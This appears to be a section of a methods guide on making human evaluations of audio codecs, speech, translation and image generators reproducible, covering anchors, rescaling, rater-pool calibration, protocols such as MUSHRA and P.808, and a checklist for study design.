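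Telling raters which clips are anchors can change the scores they give. Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, repeated the test at a third laboratory with the same clips, software and procedure. They trained two groups of eight students and played the anchors to both, but told only one group that these clips were anchors. That group scored the anchors over 10 points lower when they appeared beside other kinds of distortion than when they appeared in a series of muffled clips. The other group's scores were mostly consistent between the two settings. The groups were small, but chance probably doesn't explain such a large difference within the same people's ratings.

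The label might lower an anchor's score from 30 to 20 while the reference stays at 100 and a codec stays at 60. Converting the scores to the old scale would then raise the codec's score to 65, even though raters' opinion of it had not changed.

Replacing the anchor with a similar one doesn't work either. Schinkel-Bielefeld found that when an anchor's quality varied, listeners shifted their rating scale by at most 60% of the change. If the new anchor is 10 points worse, a conversion that assumes a full shift will be wrong by at least 4 points for systems of similar quality. In *MUSHRA–1S*, the codec Stablecodec scored lower than its rival ESC when the anchor was speech compressed to 6 kilobits per second, but higher when the anchor was compressed to 9. The researchers couldn't explain the reversal, and no linear conversion of the scores can correct it.

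Anchors may also fall in the wrong part of the range. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) describes a Hindi test of speech synthesisers in which the anchor, a degraded human recording, scored 70.81, higher than every synthesiser. The recording had probably kept the natural rhythm and intonation that raters were listening for. With no anchor below the synthesisers, converting their scores would require extrapolation.

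*Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the International Telecommunication Union's MUSHRA standard (BS.1534), allows organisers to add anchors to the two compulsory ones, but says these "should not be used for rescaling results between different tests". Lechler and colleagues nevertheless recommend rescaling when there are too many codecs for one test. They set the reference to 100 in every test and the anchor to its average across the tests. This is reasonable for tests that share a rater pool, a test page and a similar range of codecs, but much riskier for tests that are years apart.

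Rating the old systems again beside the new one is safer than converting scores between studies, because raters compare them all in the same test. When raters heard three synthesisers from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge beside modern voices, the old systems' scores fell by a full point but their ranking stayed the same. A laboratory that used those systems as anchors to convert new scores to the old scale would add a point to every score, so a modern voice rated 4.5 would get 5.5, which is impossible on a five-point scale.

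The extra ratings often cost little. Otani, Togashi and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.05 to judge an image in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. With 1,000 prompts and three ratings per image, each old generator would add $150 before platform fees. The number of systems that fit in one trial can be a tighter limit. ITU recommends at most 12 signals in a MUSHRA trial, including the reference and anchors, and Lechler and colleagues advise no more than six conditions for crowd workers. A laboratory with dozens of old systems should therefore rerun those closest in quality to the new one, which is possible only if someone saved their outputs.

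### Comparing two rater pools

If two pools rate the same outputs on the same page, general harshness cancels out of this difference:

pool effect = (A − B in pool 1) − (A − B in pool 2)

Suppose A leads B by 0.30 points in the first pool and 0.05 in the second, each with a standard error of 0.10. The pool effect is the difference between these leads, 0.25, with a standard error of 0.14. It is not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that the pools disagree, even though only the first lead is significant on its own. ITU's MUSHRA standard describes a similar test for a whole set of systems. It requires both laboratories to use the same combinations of systems and clips, and advises equal group sizes because the usual analysis becomes invalid if the sizes differ by more than 10%.

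A team shouldn't rescale the pools' scores with anchors before making this comparison. Rescaling changes the gaps between systems, so it could remove part of the effect the team wants to measure or create a false one.

Sometimes two pools can't rate the same outputs. A translator who reads Zulu, for example, may be unable to judge a translation into Georgian. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by giving translators of 14 languages a shared calibration set in English. The study used XSTS, a 1-to-5 scale that measures how closely two sentences match in meaning, with little regard for fluency.

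Each pair in the calibration set consisted of a machine translation into English and a human reference translation. There were 1,000 pairs, all with agreed scores from earlier raters. The translators rated this set as well as about 1,000 translations in each direction for their own language. Then

adjusted score = raw score + (agreed average − these raters' average on the calibration set)

If the agreed average is 3.0 and a language's raters average 3.2, the adjustment subtracts 0.2 from all their scores. It lowered the Slovenian scores by 0.41 and raised the Bulgarian ones by 0.49, which cut Slovenian–English's lead over Bulgarian–English from 1.18 points to 0.28. Most of the apparent difference in translation quality therefore came from differences in rater severity, provided that people judge two English sentences as strictly as they judge a translation against its source.

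Licht and colleagues compared the results with spmBLEU, an automatic metric that counts matching pieces of words, because they had no true scores to check against. After the adjustment, the Pearson correlation across all language directions rose from 0.797 to 0.854. For translation into English, it rose from 0.897 to 0.946. This second result is more informative because every system had the same English reference translations. The increases support the adjustment but don't show that it makes scores more reproducible, since nobody repeated the evaluation with new translators.

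The team also tried a straight-line conversion with a second fixed point, the score for human translations. The overall correlation was 0.839, slightly below that of the simple shift. Using the second point means assuming that human translations are equally good in every language, which may have introduced another error.

The evidence for the XSTS scale itself is mixed. In an earlier experiment with six languages, average agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.55 for a four-point version of XSTS and 0.43 for direct assessment on a five-point scale. But XSTS did better in only seven of the 12 language directions.

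*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on a large multilingual translation project, used XSTS and a calibration set to combine scores from several studies. The method suits that purpose because it corrects for raters' severity, but it can't correct for differences in taste. If it shifts the scores of every system for a language by the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

### Tracking one product over time

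If a product's score rises from 3.9 to 4.1, either the product or the raters may have changed. A team can separate the two effects by having each new group of raters judge saved outputs from an old version alongside outputs from the current one. It should then report the difference between the two versions' scores.

Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, measured how much a fixed comparison point helps make repeated runs comparable. They ran the same speech test on five days, each time with about 89 new crowd workers, who rated four systems that remove background noise and the original noisy speech. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in scores that comes from the systems rather than from differences between runs, was 0.719 for ordinary mean opinion scores (MOS). It was 0.907 after Naderi and Cutler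 subtracted each run's score for the noisy speech.

Even after the subtraction, the best system's lead over noisy speech ranged from 0.42 to 0.52 points. A rise of 0.05 in such a test would not give a product team good evidence of progress. Five runs with the same clips and page also can't show how well the method works over several years.

A correction worked less well when Naderi and Cutler compared crowd scores with older laboratory scores for 50 kinds of damaged telephone speech. The typical error was 0.237 points, and fitting a straight line reduced it only to 0.214. With 96 votes for each kind in each study, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.14 if individual votes have a standard deviation of one point. The rest of the error probably reflects real differences that a straight line can't remove.

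*MUSHRA–1S* recommends its one-system format for tracking, with the scores rescaled to a constant anchor and reference. In a test of four similar codecs, its scores were within 0.53 points of those from a standard MUSHRA test. In another test, the largest difference was 3.38 points. These experiments compared formats, not results from different years, so the recommendation still needs a long-term test.

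Old versions eventually become too weak to be useful anchors. A team can link each study directly to the first as long as the same anchors appear in every study, but errors accumulate if it keeps replacing them. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.3. The team can slow this accumulation by replacing one anchor at a time and rating the old and new anchors together for at least one round.

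Developers may also gradually tune the product to fixed inputs, so each round should include some new inputs, run through both the old and current versions. This requires keeping a working copy of the old version as well as its outputs.

### What the written protocols require

Written protocols make it easier to repeat a study, but there is little evidence about how much they improve the results. The best evidence concerns P.808, ITU's standard for crowdsourced speech tests, whose current edition is *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). ITU presents the method as a complement to laboratory tests. The standard covers the test material, design and procedure, including the hearing, equipment and attention checks that Sach and colleagues used.

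Naderi and Cutler compared ratings that passed their version of these checks with ratings that failed. Across the five runs, the intraclass correlation was 0.719 for the passing ratings and 0.286 for the failing ones. The checks probably help, but this comparison exaggerates their effect because only about one submission in nine failed, and averages from so few ratings would vary more between runs even if the raters had been careful. A check for headsets made no clear difference, although the software detected a headset in only 40% of sessions.

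For MUSHRA, ITU requires training before the test and recommends experienced listeners and clips of about ten seconds. It also recommends excluding anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90, or the better anchor above 90, on more than 15% of the clips. ITU says 20 raters are often enough when test conditions are tightly controlled, but the result strictly applies only to the experienced listeners who took part.

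The repeat study by Dick and colleagues gives this standard some support. After four training sessions, students with about two years' audio experience distinguished the quality levels in much the same way as experts with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, though the students gave slightly higher scores. All the laboratories followed much the same procedure, so the study can't show how much worse the agreement would have been without it.

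Image researchers had no comparable standard, so Otani and colleagues proposed one in 2023. They first surveyed 37 papers on generating images from text, of which only 20 included a human evaluation. Of those 20, four reported the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed. In the proposed protocol, crowd workers score each image from 1 to 5 for realism and for how well it matches the prompt, using a specific description for every point on the scale.

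Otani and colleagues prefer scores to pairwise choices because baseline systems soon become outdated, which makes comparisons over time almost impossible. Their concern is fair, but scores also depend on the other systems in the test, so a later study would still need to include some of the earlier study's images.

In the team's pilots, both the wording of the question and the screening of workers changed the results. When workers rated image quality with general labels such as "good" and "poor", agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.18. It was 0.39 when the question asked whether the image looked like a real photograph and each answer had a specific label, though some of this gain may come from asking an easier question. Workers who met only age and experience requirements scored Stable Diffusion images 0.97 points below real photographs for realism. Among workers with Mechanical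 Turk's "Master" status, the gap was 1.93 points.

In the full evaluation, four generators kept the same order for realism on three sets of prompts, but their order for matching the prompt was less stable. GLIDE came last on ordinary photo captions but second on a set of deliberately difficult prompts, where it did not differ significantly from the two generators below it. Two teams could therefore follow the protocol exactly and still publish different rankings if they chose different prompts. Otani and colleagues suggest a minimum of more than 500 prompts in one place and more than 100 in another, but the right number depends on how close the systems are. They did not repeat the full evaluation with new raters, so its reproducibility is untested.

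The Human Evaluation Datasheet, which Shimorina and Belz published in 2022, is a reporting form for evaluations in natural language processing. Belz and colleagues used seven of its questions to describe earlier repeats:

- how many items per system raters judged
- how many raters took part
- which answers they could give
- whether they scored, compared or annotated the outputs
- whether they judged correctness, general quality or a particular feature
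- whether they judged form, content or both
- whether they judged each output alone, against its input or against something else

A completed datasheet would fill many of the gaps that make studies hard to repeat. When Belz and colleagues examined 26 experiments using only public information, they could tell what instructions raters received for three of the experiments and whether raters had a training session for one. However, a datasheet can describe a badly designed study as accurately as a good one. Belz and colleagues did not test whether evaluations with a datasheet are more reproducible.

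### A practical design

A team should begin with a small pilot with people from the intended pool. Asking them afterwards what they thought the question meant can reveal ambiguous wording before it affects the main study. The pilot also gives a rough idea of how much raters differ, which helps the team choose the number of raters.

Before collecting the main ratings, the team should write down which systems it will compare, which raters it will exclude, and how it will calculate scores and test significance. Otherwise it may try several analyses and report the most favourable one, which makes a false positive more likely. The plan should have the same raters judge all the systems and should use standard errors clustered by rater.

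The team should save the outputs exactly as the raters received them, including the image size or sound level. It should also take screenshots of the recruitment notice, instructions, practice questions and rating page, since the platform may change or close. The page's code is useful too. Because the ODAQ researchers had released their clips and listening software, a third laboratory could add 16 raters to the original 26 under nearly the same conditions.

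Averages aren't enough for a later reanalysis, so the team should release every rating, along with an anonymous rater code, the item, the order of presentation, the time and the reason for any exclusion. Other researchers can then recalculate the errors, try different exclusion rules or reweight the pool to match a population. Detailed personal data could identify raters, so broad age groups are safer than exact ages.

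Finally, a second pool should repeat part of the study. In an evaluation the size of Otani and colleagues' main one, with 1,000 prompts and five sets of images, repeating a random quarter of the prompts would cost about $190 in payments to raters. The repeat would detect only large differences between pools. If the gap between two systems has a standard error of 0.05 in the main study, its standard error in the repeat would be about 0.10. The gap would have to differ by about 0.22 points between the pools for the difference to be significant.

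For the same money, the team could repeat two of the five sets on 625 prompts and detect a change of about 0.16 points. But leaving out the other systems changes the comparison set, which could itself alter the gap. Repeating all five is better unless the study's main conclusion depends on one close pair. Either way, the team should choose the subset before seeing the main results, because the most striking results tend to shrink when repeated.

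A short checklist for the whole study:

- Decide whether the systems, the raters or the date will vary, and keep the rest as constant as possible.
- Rate old systems again beside new ones. Use anchors to convert scores only when this is impossible, and report the unconverted scores too.
- Use identical anchor files each time, above and below the expected range, and give every group of raters the same information about them.
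- Pilot the question, the screening and the page.
- Write down the analysis and exclusion rules before the main ratings arrive.
- Save the inputs, outputs, page code and screenshots.
- Report how many people the screening removed.
- Release individual ratings with anonymous rater codes.
- Repeat a preselected part with a second pool, and publish the result even if it disagrees.
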